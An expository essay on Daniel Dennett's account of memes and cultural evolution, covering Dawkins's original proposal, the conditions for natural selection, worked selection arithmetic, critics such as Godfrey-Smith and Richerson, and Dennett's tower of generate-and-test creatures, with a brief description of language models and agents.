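# Memes and cultural evolution without a central mind: Dennett's account, its rivals, and what it implies for AI and human learning

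## Natural selection as a general process, and the idea of the meme

Cultural evolution is the change, over years or centuries, in the words, techniques, customs and beliefs that people learn from one another. Researchers disagree about how to explain it. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher who wrote mostly about minds and evolution, held that much of human culture came about in roughly the same way as wings and eyes. In his view, people copied some items more often than others, those items became common, and over time this process built up useful designs that no one had planned. Other researchers agree that culture changes in an orderly way but doubt that copying and selection explain the order. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, because AI systems learn from human writing and people read and repeat what those systems produce.

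A *meme* is an item of culture, such as a word, tune, technique or belief, that people copy from one another. Captioned joke pictures on the internet borrowed the name. Susan Blackmore, a psychologist who has written on memes since the 1990s, notes that most people now associate the word with these pictures, but she returns to the older sense in *Gene and Meme* (Blackmore, 2024).

### The three conditions

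Darwin wrote about organisms, so anyone who wants to apply his theory to tunes needs a version of it with the organisms taken out. Dennett (1990), in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, a lecture to the American Society for Aesthetics, gave one. Evolution by natural selection occurs, he said, whenever these conditions hold:

1. Variation: there is a steady supply of elements that differ from one another.
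2. Heredity or replication: the elements can make copies of themselves.
3. Differential fitness: elements leave different numbers of copies in a given time, and the number depends on how an element's own features interact with its surroundings.

Dennett took this list of conditions from biology, and he pointed out that he could state it without mentioning organic molecules, nutrition or even life. Genes meet the conditions, and so would anything else that comes in varieties whose features affect how many copies they leave. The conditions hold whether someone chooses what gets copied, as a pigeon breeder does, or no one does. Either way, types that leave more copies than their rivals make up a growing share of the total, however rare they were at the start. This is simple arithmetic, which is why Dennett could apply the list to culture without first settling how well people understand what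 they copy.

The last part of the third condition requires that the feature itself cause the difference in reproduction. Suppose a town has two spellings of a surname, and the only printer who uses one of them dies in a fire. The other spelling takes over, but not because of any feature of either spelling. Biologists call this kind of change drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that saying variants reproduce at different rates leaves open whether the cause was selection or drift. If it was selection, one would expect a similar result if the same situation came round again.

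The second condition, heredity, is more contentious. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that it doesn't require faithful copies. His *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) compares the standard formulations, including two by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, and concludes that parents and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. If tall people have more children than short people, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average, even though few children grow to exactly a parent's height. This matters for culture because people garble what they pass on, and some researchers doubt that "copying" is the right word for what they do.

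Godfrey-Smith also did not require variation to be random. On his view, the theory can still apply to culture even though, as critics often object, inventors and composers vary things on purpose, whereas mutations are blind. But selection may then explain less of the result, because part of the explanation is how the inventor came up with good candidates.

### Replicator, vehicle, fitness

The vocabulary for this comes largely from the Oxford zoologist Richard Dawkins, whose book *The Selfish Gene* appeared in 1976. A *replicator* is anything whose copies resemble it and whose features affect how many copies there are. Dawkins did not always define the term so strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his 1982 definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which would include any photocopied sheet of paper. The stricter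 sense is more useful here because it excludes things whose features don't affect how often they are copied. A tax form, for example, has many copies because the law requires it, and rewording a paragraph would not change how many are made.

A *vehicle* carries replicators, and how well it does in its environment determines how many copies they leave. For genes, the vehicles are mostly organisms. For memes, Dennett counted pictures, books and sayings, while Dawkins put more emphasis on brains. If a bread recipe is written on an index card, the method is the meme and the card is a vehicle for it. If the card is legible and the loaf is good, neighbours ask for the recipe. The philosopher David Hull preferred the word "interactor" because "vehicle" suggests something passive, whereas selection depends on active interaction with an environment.

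The *fitness* of a cultural item is the number of copies it leaves in a given time. Biologists usually define an organism's fitness as its expected number of offspring, an average that sets aside individual luck. Fitness in this sense does not imply health or merit. A false rumour that each hearer tells to two more people is twice as fit as a correct report that each hearer tells to one. Fitness also depends on the setting, so a pun that spreads widely in English may leave no copies in Finnish.

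Dawkins listed longevity, fecundity and copying-fidelity as the qualities that make a replicator fit, but he thought the lifespan of any single copy mattered little. The copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in his head would die with him, and the one in his student songbook would not last much longer, yet he expected there to be copies of the tune for centuries.

### What Dawkins proposed, and how he hedged it

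The word "meme" first appeared in Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, the closing chapter of the first edition of *The Selfish Gene*. The ten chapters before it explained animal behaviour by its effects on the survival of genes. In this one, Dawkins argued that genes are special only because they are replicators. Life on another planet might use silicon, or no chemistry at all, but he was willing to bet that it would evolve through the differential survival of things that replicate. He suggested that human culture already provided a second example. He wanted a short noun that sounded like "gene", so he shortened "mimeme", from a Greek root for imitation. His examples of memes were tunes, ideas, catch-phrases, clothes fashions, and ways of making pots or building arches.

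One of Dawkins's first illustrations of cultural transmission came from birds. On an island off New Zealand, the zoologist P. F. Jenkins had recorded about nine songs among the male saddlebacks, with each male singing one or a few of them. By comparing fathers with sons, Jenkins showed that the songs were not inherited genetically and that young males learned them from neighbouring territories. Occasionally a bird got a song wrong, and in several cases the new version stayed stable for years and younger males learned it. The songs therefore show variation and non-genetic heredity. But Dawkins's account gives no evidence for the third condition, that some songs spread further than others *because of* how they sounded.

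The claim Dawkins cared most about was that a cultural trait may have evolved as it did simply because it was "advantageous to itself". His fellow biologists, faced with a custom such as a religious rule, would look for some advantage to the believers' genes or to their group. Dawkins used celibacy as an example. A gene for celibacy would have almost no chance of spreading. But if marriage takes up time a priest would otherwise spend influencing the young, the habit of celibacy could spread by teaching even though it reduces the number of children priests have. Dawkins offered this as a supposition for the sake of argument, and it should not be taken as an established explanation.

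Phrases like "advantageous to itself" are easy to misunderstand, and Dawkins tried to prevent this. When he wrote that genes "try" to increase their numbers, he meant that the genes we find around us tend to be those whose effects happened to increase their numbers. The same explanation applies to memes, which have no aims. Memes compete because a person can attend to only one or a few things at once, and because newspapers and library shelves have limited room.

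Dawkins saw weak points in the idea himself. He could not say in general how big a meme is, so he counted as one unit whatever is distinctive enough for people to lift out and repeat by itself, such as the phrase from Beethoven's Ninth that a European radio station used as its call-sign. He also admitted to being "on shaky ground" about copying-fidelity. For example, he owed much of the book to the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers, but he had reworded them, changed them to suit his own purposes and mixed them with other people's.

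Dawkins later distanced himself further from the more ambitious version of the claim, in passages collected in Dennett's lecture. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), he suggested that the idea's main value might be in clarifying genetic selection, more than in helping us understand culture. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), he called the comparison inspiring but easy to take too far. In his notes to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, he described his designs on human culture as "modest almost to vanishing point" and said he was not sure whether culture meets the conditions for a form of Darwinism to begin.

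Dennett saw this as a retreat under criticism. He blamed scholars in the humanities who had classed Dawkins as a sociobiologist (someone who explains social behaviour by genes) and rejected whatever he said about culture. Dawkins denied having retreated. In *The Selfish Meme* (Time, 1999), adapted from his introduction to a book by Blackmore, he wrote that his original purpose had been negative. After ten chapters on genes, he had wanted readers to see that DNA was incidental and that any replicator could take its place.

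Dawkins's 1976 chapter on memes can be read as speculation or as a theory of culture. He twice called his account speculative. But he also quoted, with evident approval, a colleague's remark that memes are living structures "not just metaphorically but technically", and he wrote that once brains can imitate, memes "will automatically take over". Memetics did not prosper as a research field. According to the 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, researchers have largely abandoned it, though they have carried some of its insights into other evolutionary approaches. Its decline leaves open how much of culture selection explains.

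### Selection without a chooser, in numbers

"Auld Lang Syne" also supplies a good case to calculate with. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne". Nearly everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". In his 1989 notes Dawkins guessed at the reason. People learn the song by ear on New Year's Eve, and the hiss of the "s" and the crack of the "k" in "sake" carry across a noisy room. A child who is unsure of the words picks up whatever she can hear. Nobody in the room prefers the new wording or is trying to spread it. (Dawkins had not tested the guess, and he remarked that the proper test would be to plant a hissing variant somewhere and see whether it spread.)

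Now put invented numbers on it. Say that 1% of singers use the new wording. Each time someone sings it, that leads on average to 1.2 singings in the next round, while each singing of the old wording leads to exactly 1. Write *p* for the new wording's share, *w* for its fitness, and mean *w* for the average fitness of the two wordings, weighted by their shares. The share in the next round is then

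p′ = p × w / (mean w)

which is the formula that LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter of an online biology textbook, derives for two competing genes. In the first round mean *w* is 0.01 × 1.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.002, so the share rises from 1% to 0.01 × 1.2 / 1.002, or just under 1.2%. That hardly looks like the beginning of a takeover.

The odds, meaning the number of new singings for every old one, start at 1 to 99. Each round multiplies the number of new singings by 1.2 and leaves the number of old ones unchanged, so it multiplies the odds by 1.2. The new wording reaches half the population when the odds reach 1 to 1, which requires them to grow by a factor of 99. This takes log 99 / log 1.2 rounds, or about 25.

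| Rounds | Share using the new wording |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.9% |
| 20 | 27.9% |
| 25 | 49.1% |
| 30 | 70.6% |
| 40 | 93.7% |
| 50 | 98.9% |

Although the advantage is the same in every round, the share grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. Only the ratio of the two fitnesses matters, so the table would not change if people were giving up the song and the wordings led to 0.6 and 0.5 further singings. A much smaller advantage eventually has the same result, but with fitnesses of 1.02 and 1, the share takes about 232 rounds to reach half.

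The formula leaves out luck, a serious omission when an item is rare. Among a hundred singers, 1% is one person, and she may stay at home that night. Luck can also look like selection. In *Evolutionary forces in language change*, Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016) showed that chance alone (drift) can produce an S-shaped rise once a researcher groups the data by period, although linguists had typically taken that curve as a sign that speakers favoured one form. They then counted about 704,000 uses of 36 English verbs with two rival past tenses in American texts from 1810 to 2009, and tested whether drift alone could explain the changes in each verb.

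For six of the verbs, they could reject drift at the usual 5% level. Four of these had moved towards the irregular form, including "sneaked" to "snuck" and "dived" to "dove", contrary to the common expectation that irregular verbs become regular over time. They could not rule out chance for "spilt" to "spilled" and "burnt" to "burned", which earlier writers had described as regularization. Six is a modest number, since about two of the 36 tests would be expected to reach that level by chance, but a test of all 36 results together also counted against drift as the whole explanation (p = 0.002). *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) has since re-examined English irregular verbs with a method that it presents as more reliable than an earlier statistical approximation, so the exact count deserves less trust than the general result. Some word forms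 do spread because of something about them, but a rise in a form's frequency is not enough to show that it is one of them.

### Language models and agents

In 1990 Dennett thought that memes still had to pass through a human mind at some stage, though he allowed that non-human evaluators might one day select and preserve them. The machines that now raise this possibility are mostly language models. A language model starts as a program that learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. Its developers then train it further by having people or other programs judge its answers and making the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. When someone uses the model, it works from its context, which is the text it has been given at that point, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents supplied. The context has a limited length, and reading it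 does not ordinarily alter what the model learned in training. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, for instance by searching the web, running programs, saving files and sending messages. Those files and messages can outlast the context in which the agent wrote them. Another agent or a person may read them later, and if someone publishes them, they can end up in the next model's training text.

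## Dennett's account of cultural selection without a chooser

If a new way of building houses spreads through a region, the obvious explanation is that people could see it was better than the old way. Dennett (1999), in *The Evolution of Culture*, took this kind of explanation as his target, though he kept a good part of it. (Dennett (2001) published a version of the essay under the same title in the philosophy journal *The Monist*.)

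### Culture as a market

Dennett says that historians and anthropologists usually treat the contents of a culture as goods that people own, look after, trade and discard when they no longer want them. This is literally true of wagons, pasta and cake recipes, which economists can study with their ordinary tools. This model treats building styles, music and creeds the same way: an item spreads when enough people judge that it is worth what they give up for it. People can judge badly, as when advertising fools them into buying a soft drink, but then the advertiser's wishes explain the sales, so the explanation still ends with someone who wanted something and worked out how to get it.

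Dennett grants that this model explains a good deal, but he complains that it takes the traders for granted. Take away everything a person has got from culture, and the model assumes that somebody is left who is "naked but rational and full of informed desires". Dennett doubts it, because people pick up many of their desires along the way. He imagines a woman whose sweet tooth leads her to buy a cookbook. The book gets her interested in a cookery course, the course is such a mess that she starts a student protest, and the protest goes so well that she ends up in education reform and wants a law degree. She was born with the sweet tooth. Her culture supplied the other goals one at a time, so they can't serve as a fixed standard for explaining what the culture contains. (Dennett goes further and holds that culture built much of the mind that does the judging.)

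He also thinks the market model cannot account for an item that spreads without benefiting the people who carry it or anyone else who promotes it. Such cases are common in biology.

### Who benefits

An ant climbs a stalk of grass. A biologist who asks what good this does the ant will get nowhere, because it does the ant no good at all. A parasitic worm, the lancet fluke, has got into its brain. The fluke can reproduce only in the gut of a sheep or similar animal, and an ant at the top of a stalk is more likely to end up there. (Strictly, the fluke in the brain dies without reproducing, and its near-identical relatives elsewhere in the ant get the ride.)

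Dennett asks the lawyer's question about any cultural item: "Cui bono?", or "Who benefits?" In the market model, only people can benefit. Dennett keeps the competition between items but argues that the item itself can also benefit. As with Dawkins's "advantageous to itself", this means only that the item leaves more copies.

Dennett borrows three terms from biology for the relations between a cultural item and its host. A parasite lowers the host's fitness, a commensal makes no difference to it, and a mutualist raises it. A better fishhook is a mutualist because it feeds more people and leads to more surviving grandchildren. In a lecture given in 1989 and published in 1990, Dennett had sorted memes more loosely, by whether people are better off with them. He considered writing and calendars good for us, grade point averages and television advertising things to put up with, and antisemitism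 and the hijacking of airliners pernicious and very hard to get rid of.

These two ways of sorting can give different results. Celibacy, Dawkins's example, is a parasite by the biological measure, yet a priest may consider his vow the best decision he ever made. Dennett mentions that farming, too, may have been bad for human genes in the long run. Calling an item a parasite is therefore unclear unless one specifies what it harms.

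An item can spread through people who don't notice it, don't care about it, or are firmly against it. Dennett's most convincing example is the time he caught himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango", a song he thought dismal and had never chosen to learn. He then told a lecture audience about it, which probably set some of them humming too. It is hard to find anyone in this story who chose the song. But a tune that sticks in the head is very different from a religion or a legal system, and the example can't show that those spread in the same way.

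Godfrey-Smith objects to looking for beneficiaries at all. He and Dennett debate this in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book with his replies. He thinks that talk of benefits and agendas has a psychological pull that misleads biologists, and that they can instead ask what would happen to a new variant if it appeared in a given population. Dennett answered that biologists in every field talk this way, including Godfrey-Smith when he explains his own best ideas, and that the book gave no example of anyone misled by it. For culture, at least, the disagreement seems to matter little. Wherever Dennett writes that an item benefits, a reader can substitute "items with this feature leave more copies", which makes it clearer what someone would have to check.

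### Competition for minds

The 1989 lecture explains why some cultural items leave more copies than others. Its explanation depends almost entirely on a shortage of minds, each of which can hold only so much. Printing alone doesn't help, because a few thousand hardback copies of a book can disappear almost without trace in a few years if nobody takes up the ideas in them.

On what Dennett calls the normal view, people accept an idea because they judge it true, or a picture because they find it beautiful, and only the exceptions need explaining, such as a falsehood that everyone believes. On the meme's-eye view, an idea spreads because it is good at getting copied, whether it is true or false. Dennett expects the two views to agree most of the time, because people would not have survived if they had usually chosen ideas that harmed them. He therefore accepts that the meme's-eye view is worth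 having only if it helps explain the exceptions.

His main exceptions are items with a feature that weakens whatever would otherwise stop them. A conspiracy theory includes a reply to the objection that there is no evidence for it, namely that the conspirators are powerful enough to have hidden the evidence. Faith, as a general attitude, discourages questioning that might lead someone to give it up. Dennett adds that faith does particularly well among rationalist ideas, presumably because protection from criticism is most useful where criticism is common. He also lists tolerance and free speech, so he doesn't mean that every item of this kind is bad.

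The chain letter is the easiest case to put numbers on. Suppose that a letter asks each recipient to send out five copies, and that 15% do so. Each letter then leads to 0.75 new ones on average, and a thousand letters dwindle to about 56 after ten rounds. Now add a paragraph about the terrible things that happened to people who broke the chain, and suppose that it frightens another 10% of recipients into copying. Each letter now leads to 1.25 new ones, and after ten rounds the thousand have become about 9,300. Three-quarters of the recipients still throw the letter away, and the rest may hate sending it. (The percentages are invented.)

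Dennett wrote that "population memetics predicts" that conspiracy theories will persist whether or not they are true. He had no counts to support this, but the claim could be tested by circulating the same story with and without its built-in answer to doubters and seeing which version people pass on more.

People defend themselves with filters, by which Dennett means rules such as "ignore everything that appears in X", where X may be a tabloid or a literary review. He illustrates them with a suggestion by the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought electronic networks could give poets a living because anyone could read a poem for a penny. Dennett replied that no lover of poetry would wade through thousands of files of doggerel, so people would pay editors to find the good poems. Rival editors with different standards would soon follow, then services that reviewed the editors, and finally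 slim electronic volumes of the best poets, which hardly anybody would buy. Such filters are themselves memes, since people copy them from one another, and Dennett expects them in any medium where attention is scarce.

Filters can also reject good work. Dennett gives the example of a magnificent march by Arthur Sullivan that would suit weddings and graduations, but is kept out of them because everyone who hears it thinks of its title, "Behold the Lord High Executioner". Bad work can even spread because it is bad. Dennett claims that some of the most reprinted articles of the twentieth century are famous because nobody believes them, since philosophy teachers need simple versions of mistaken ideas that first-year students can refute.

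As filters get stricter, competing to get past them takes more resources. Shops on a commercial strip put up ever larger signs because their neighbours do. Dennett compares the signs to redwoods, which would get just as much sunlight if they all stayed short. Academia has a similar escalation, with specialised journals, book reviews and reviews of book reviews.

The roadside signs are a weaker example than they look, as Dennett partly admits in a note. Each shopkeeper wants customers' money, so each has a good reason to build a higher sign than the shop next door, and an economist can explain the result without mentioning memes. The cases that favour Dennett's account are those where no one profits from the spread or aims at it, like the tune he couldn't get rid of.

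### From drumming to Bach

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon and dog breeders, and Dennett borrows his division of selection into three kinds. In methodical selection, breeders set out to create a new strain. In unconscious selection, which is much older, people simply keep and breed from their best animals, and change the breed without intending to. Darwin gave the King Charles spaniel as an example. Unconscious selection still happens. According to Dennett, firms that supplied laboratory mice and rats probably bred short lives into them by accident, because they favoured animals that matured early. Natural selection works without anyone choosing. Dennett adds genetic engineering as a fourth kind, in which people depend less on the variation they happen to find and go more directly to the design they want.

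Dennett then tells a story about music that passes through the same four grades. He picked music because it seemed a hard case. The psychologist Steven Pinker had written that music was useless as far as biological cause and effect are concerned. Dennett calls his story a "Just-so Story" and doesn't present it as history.

Dennett's account starts with natural selection. In his example, a distant ancestor sits on a log and bangs it with a stick for no reason. He finds the noise slightly better than silence, so he does it again. Others nearby have some tendency to imitate, like football spectators whose legs twitch when a player kicks, and they start drumming too. The habit may be useless, or even harmful if it scares away game, but it spreads anyway, as a cold does.

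Dennett expects less harmful versions of drumming to replace more harmful ones, other things being equal, because healthy drummers have more chances to pass the habit on. But if louder drumming attracts more imitators and also scares off more game, the more harmful version could still replace the less harmful one.

Unconscious selection begins when the drummers start to hum. Some hums catch on more than others, and people enjoy having started a hum that everybody has taken up. They also like varying the speed and pitch. These small preferences determine which hums get repeated, so over time the stock of tunes changes to suit them, even though no one is trying to improve the group's music.

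Bach selected methodically. He inherited instruments that people had refined over a very long time, a good system of notation, and a worked-out theory of counterpoint. For his chorale cantatas he chose hymn tunes that congregations had sung for generations and that had already proved memorable. He varied them, combined them and tried to strengthen what was good in them, much as a breeder works from proven stock.

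Dennett asks whether Bach's technical command makes him a memetic engineer as well as a breeder, but doesn't draw a firm line between the two. He stresses that even an engineer can't decide how widely a work will be copied. In 1955 Leonard Bernstein, who had many professional honours but no hit song, described trying to write one with a composer friend. They thought the standard was so low that it would be easy, but they failed. Bernstein said it would be nice to hear somebody accidentally whistle something of his, just once. He got his wish a few years later with *West Side Story*.

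From this Dennett concludes that deliberate design is a special case of natural selection. Darwin contrasted the breeder with nature to show that selection can work without a mind, but it can also work with one. The three conditions for selection neither require nor exclude a mind, and a pigeon breeder is a very important part of a pigeon's environment.

That seems right as a matter of definition, but it settles little about the market model, which can account for Bernstein's failure because skilled producers often misjudge their customers. Dennett reports in *Perspectives on Cultural Evolution* that Godfrey-Smith said at a 2014 workshop in Santa Fe that if people choose cleverly enough, their choices, rather than imitation and selection, can explain why good designs recur and build up. Someone who wants to know why a cantata is good will learn more from how Bach composed than from how often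 his rivals' cantatas were copied. Dennett can fairly answer that the hymn tunes, the notation and the keyboard all have histories of their own, and that no single genius invented them.

The drumming story partly answers Pinker's puzzle by describing how a habit that takes time and energy could become universal without helping anyone to survive or have children. It contains no evidence about whether music actually began that way.

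### Competence without comprehension

Dennett's last big book on the subject, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), bases this account on a more general idea, that competence (being able to do something well) doesn't require comprehension (understanding why it works). His own summary of the book, *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2018), starts with a bacterium, which has millions of moving parts. The parts have their shapes for good engineering reasons, and the bacterium benefits without knowing any of those reasons. Natural selection produced the arrangement, and biologists worked out the reasons billions of years later.

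Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales, because they exist before anyone thinks of them. A cuckoo chick that pushes its host's eggs out of the nest has no idea why this benefits it.

The word "reason" may seem to have changed its meaning here. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of the book, discusses this worry using Dennett's comparison of a termite mound and Gaudí's Sagrada Família, which have surprisingly similar shapes. There are reasons for both shapes, but only Gaudí could state his reasons, think about them and change them. The review treats this use of "reason" more as a recommendation than as the conclusion of an argument. Dennett needs it for his account of culture, though, because if good design always required somebody who understood it, every useful custom would need an inventor who saw its point.

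The review cites an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In the nineteenth century, an Aboriginal people in eastern Australia ate flour made from the tough spore-cases of a fern. They prepared it by a long recipe, but none of them knew which few steps, such as mixing the flour with ash, were needed to make it digestible.

The cooks were competent without understanding the chemistry, but the case doesn't show how the ash got into the recipe. Selection would require rival recipes, of which the ones with ash were copied more often, either because the people who ate the food did better or because others preferred to imitate them. Alternatively, one observant cook may have noticed the effect of ash, and later cooks may have forgotten the reason. The review argues that selection on memes is well placed to explain cases like this, and it may be, but an observer who arrives after the recipe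 has settled can't tell which history occurred.

The ten researchers at the Santa Fe workshop came from rival schools, but they agreed on something close to Dennett's general claim. By his account, they thought it was largely a mistake to credit cultural advances mainly to the insights of individuals who understand what they are doing. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, a leading critic of memes, added that not understanding a practice can help it spread, because in some ways people find it easier to trust what they cannot judge for themselves.

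### Words

The book defines a meme as a "way of behaving (roughly)" that people can copy, transmit, remember and teach, as quoted in a critique, *The "Thinking Meme" Meme* (2021). A handshake or a method of tying knots would count, but Dennett's favourite examples are words, which he calls "memes that can be pronounced" in *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018).

Words suit his purpose because they are useful and nearly all of them lack a designer. In a video for the website Big Think, Dennett says that a person may know 50,000 to 70,000 words, very few of which anyone coined deliberately. In his view, the first memes were catchy habits that, like cold viruses, needed only to avoid doing too much harm to the people who carried them. Early speakers did not take up words because they foresaw what language would be good for. Memes began to compete on usefulness later, when people who had picked up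 better ways of doing things fared better than others, whether or not anyone noticed why.

That account includes two processes. A catchy habit spreads because people copy it readily, while a useful one may spread because the people who have it survive and prosper, leaving more of them to copy. The same arithmetic describes the habit's growing share in both cases, but evidence for one process is not evidence for the other.

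In his reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett extends the point to adults who speak today. He argues that a person can use words before she understands what words are and what they mean. Children use words first and understand them gradually. Adults keep adjusting what they mean by a word to match what other people seem to mean by it, mostly without noticing.

This last observation makes the comparison with viruses look too strong, at least for language as we know it. People who talk are usually trying to communicate something, and they drop expressions that fail. Millions of these small choices could shape a vocabulary that nobody designed. That would be Darwin's unconscious selection, with people's purposes contributing at every step. Dawkins's "meme" is an exception to Dennett's rule about coinage, though nobody planned what most people now mean by it.

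### How culture becomes less Darwinian

If people's purposes can matter more or less, then cultural change can be more or less Darwinian. Dennett represents this with Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", a cube whose three axes stand for features that vary by degree. One can place a process in the cube without having to declare it Darwinian or not. Godfrey-Smith also uses the term "de-Darwinizing" for a population that moves away from the clear cases of natural selection over time. For example, the cells in an animal's body descend from single cells that competed freely with one another, but they mostly don't compete unless they become cancerous.

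The cube in Dennett's 2017 book has one axis for how far people comprehend the changes in their culture, one for how large a part chance plays in finding new variants, and one for how far someone directs the process from above. *Mental Evolution* works through several examples, including two that fit neither extreme:

| Example | Comprehension | Role of chance | Direction from above |
|---|---|---|---|
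| A shift in how people pronounce a word | Very low | Large | Very little |
| The discovery of brain cells that respond to lines, which depended on a crack in a glass slide | High | Large | Strong |
| A computer search that finds a new use for a cancer drug, for unknown reasons | Low | Small | Strong |
| A proof in number theory | High | Small | Strong |

Dennett claims that human culture started near the corner with the pronunciation shift and has been spreading towards the corner with the proof. In his 2013 talk *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, he says that people do value, buy, sell and preserve cultural treasures for good reasons, but that this market model describes only the most recent period. The meme's-eye view is needed most for the early days, before anybody could value things in that way.

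Dennett's example of top-down design is Alan Turing's computer. Nobody would have paid for the Manchester machine without drawings and a proof that the idea could work, so understanding came before the machine. But Dennett doesn't think anyone's work is purely top-down. He dismissed Picasso's boast that he didn't search but found as "Baloney". Most of life falls between that extreme and design without understanding. For example, a chess player makes a move, realises afterwards how clever it was, and doesn't admit that it was luck.

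The cube lets Dennett answer critics such as Pinker, who object that natural selection can't explain culture because too much of it shows the marks of intelligent decisions. He can agree that people made those decisions and treat them as a late development of the same history. It is less clear how much selection still matters for intelligently designed culture. *Mental Evolution* presents his view as being that natural selection drops out as rational direction takes over, leaving memes as raw material. But Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Boudry*, insists that intelligently designed memes are "just as governed, in the end, by natural selection" as domesticated animals are.

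These statements are compatible if one separates an item's origin from what happens to it afterwards. An engineer may design a bridge with full understanding, but whether anyone builds another like it still depends on other people. Dennett uses "Darwinian" for both, so it is easy to lose track of which he means.

Other researchers at Santa Fe disputed Dennett's claim that culture has become less Darwinian. When he pointed to concentrated research and development as a sign of this change, Peter Richerson, a leading mathematical modeler of culture, answered "Nuts Dan!" Richerson wrote that Silicon Valley is a Darwinian pressure cooker, in which engineers make marginal improvements to existing designs and a ruthless market selects among the products. Dennett replied that this was methodical selection, because preconceptions narrow the search and minds that are good at detecting quality have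 tested the winners. Blackmore also thinks Dennett has the direction of change wrong, because technology has made copying more exact and has begun to take over the designer's job.

Richerson and Dennett hardly disagree about what happens in Silicon Valley, but Richerson gives more weight to the competition among products and Dennett to the foresight that goes into them. Since Dennett places his examples in the cube by judgement rather than measurement, the cube can't show which way culture as a whole is moving.

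### A point of view, and no formal theory

Dennett is more modest about memes than his livelier phrases suggest. When he writes in 1999 that the ultimate beneficiary is the meme itself, he adds at once that this is not "a bold empirical claim" that rules out people who invent and appreciate things. He is proposing a point of view for comparing hypotheses, including the traditional ones, without deciding beforehand who benefits. In a note to the same essay he concedes that Dawkins's account is "hardly a theory at all" next to the work of biologists who had built models of cultural evolution. Dawkins had no mathematics, no quantitative predictions and no systematic survey of the evidence. But Dennett thought he had an important idea that the model-builders had missed, that a cultural item can benefit from its own features.

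By 2018 Dennett had given up on memetics as a separate science. In his reply to the philosopher Maarten Boudry, he remarks that biologists find the concepts of predator and niche very useful, but nobody has founded a field of "predatorology". Critics may object that a point of view can't explain anything if it rules nothing out.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan raised a more specific challenge, which Boudry and Hofhuis (2018) take up in *Parasites of the Mind*. She questioned how a cultural item could come to have purposes that conflict with those of the people who carry it. She allowed that human learning has side effects and mishaps, but saw no reason why these should systematically produce memes with purposes of their own. Dennett answers by returning to the ant. The fluke does not understand what it is doing, but its effect on the ant is no mishap, because natural selection shaped it. He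 argues that a meme can also evolve to serve its own purposes without understanding them.

This shows that it could happen. Biologists believe it of the fluke because the climbing fits the fluke's life cycle so exactly. To believe it of a particular creed or rumour, we would want similar evidence, such as a series of versions in which the ones that exploited their hosts better left more copies. Showing that the creed is harmful and common isn't enough.

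Dennett also agrees that the meme's-eye view adds almost nothing for much of modern culture, and he accepts Boudry's example of Einstein's equation E=mc², which physicists repeat because it belongs to a well-tested theory. But he points out that nobody prints Maxwell's equations or Newton's F=ma on T-shirts, and that most people who can recite Einstein's equation have only the vaguest idea what it means. Physics explains how the equation became famous among physicists, but explaining the T-shirts requires looking at what made it easy to remember and pleasing to display. Dennett leaves that to psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists.

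## How culture builds a learner, on Dennett's view

Dennett objected that the market model of culture takes for granted a person who already knows what she wants, so he had to explain where such a person comes from. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett (1974) had already required that psychology explain intelligence without assuming more intelligence, such as that of a wise Creator or of clever little people at the controls of the nervous system. Darwin's theory met this requirement for bodies, because one process produces candidates, another tests them, and neither has to be clever. Dennett thought learning and thinking must work in a similar way.

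### Four kinds of creature

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) called the result the "Tower of Generate-and-Test", in which each storey adds a new way of producing and testing candidates. Poisonous mushrooms are a convenient example, though not Dennett's.

Darwinian creatures occupy the lowest level of Dennett's scheme. Their genes mutate and recombine, producing organisms of different designs, and those with worse designs are more likely to die before they breed. If some insects hatch with a distaste for a poisonous mushroom and others with a liking for it, the distaste will spread over generations, even though no single insect learns anything.

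Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can change during their own lives. They try different actions, and built-in reinforcers, such as the pleasure of food or the misery of nausea, make them repeat those that went well and avoid those that went badly. An animal that survives a bad nibble of a mushroom may leave that kind alone afterwards.

Popperian creatures avoid some of that risk by testing possible actions in their heads. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The test is an inner model of the world, which has to contain enough information about the real world that the actions it favours usually turn out well. It doesn't have to be a miniature copy. (A little stove in the head, Dennett remarks, would have to burn a little finger.)

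Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, stock that inner model with things other people have designed. Gregory pointed out that a pair of scissors is both a product of intelligence and a source of it, because it lets its user do quickly and safely what she might never have worked out alone. He called words "mind-tools". Someone with a field guide, for example, can avoid a kind of mushroom because it poisoned a stranger a century ago.

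Culture therefore helps at both stages. It supplies candidates that no one would think of unaided, such as recipes, plans and hypotheses, and better tests, such as arithmetic, measurement and other people's objections. Dennett puts science at the top because scientists generate and test on purpose and make their mistakes in public, where others can correct them. He says chimpanzees may be good judges of one another's minds, but they never get to compare their judgments.

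It is easy to place an animal on too high a storey of Dennett's tower. Beaver dams look planned, but beavers plastered loudspeakers with mud when a researcher named Wilsson played recordings of running water through them.

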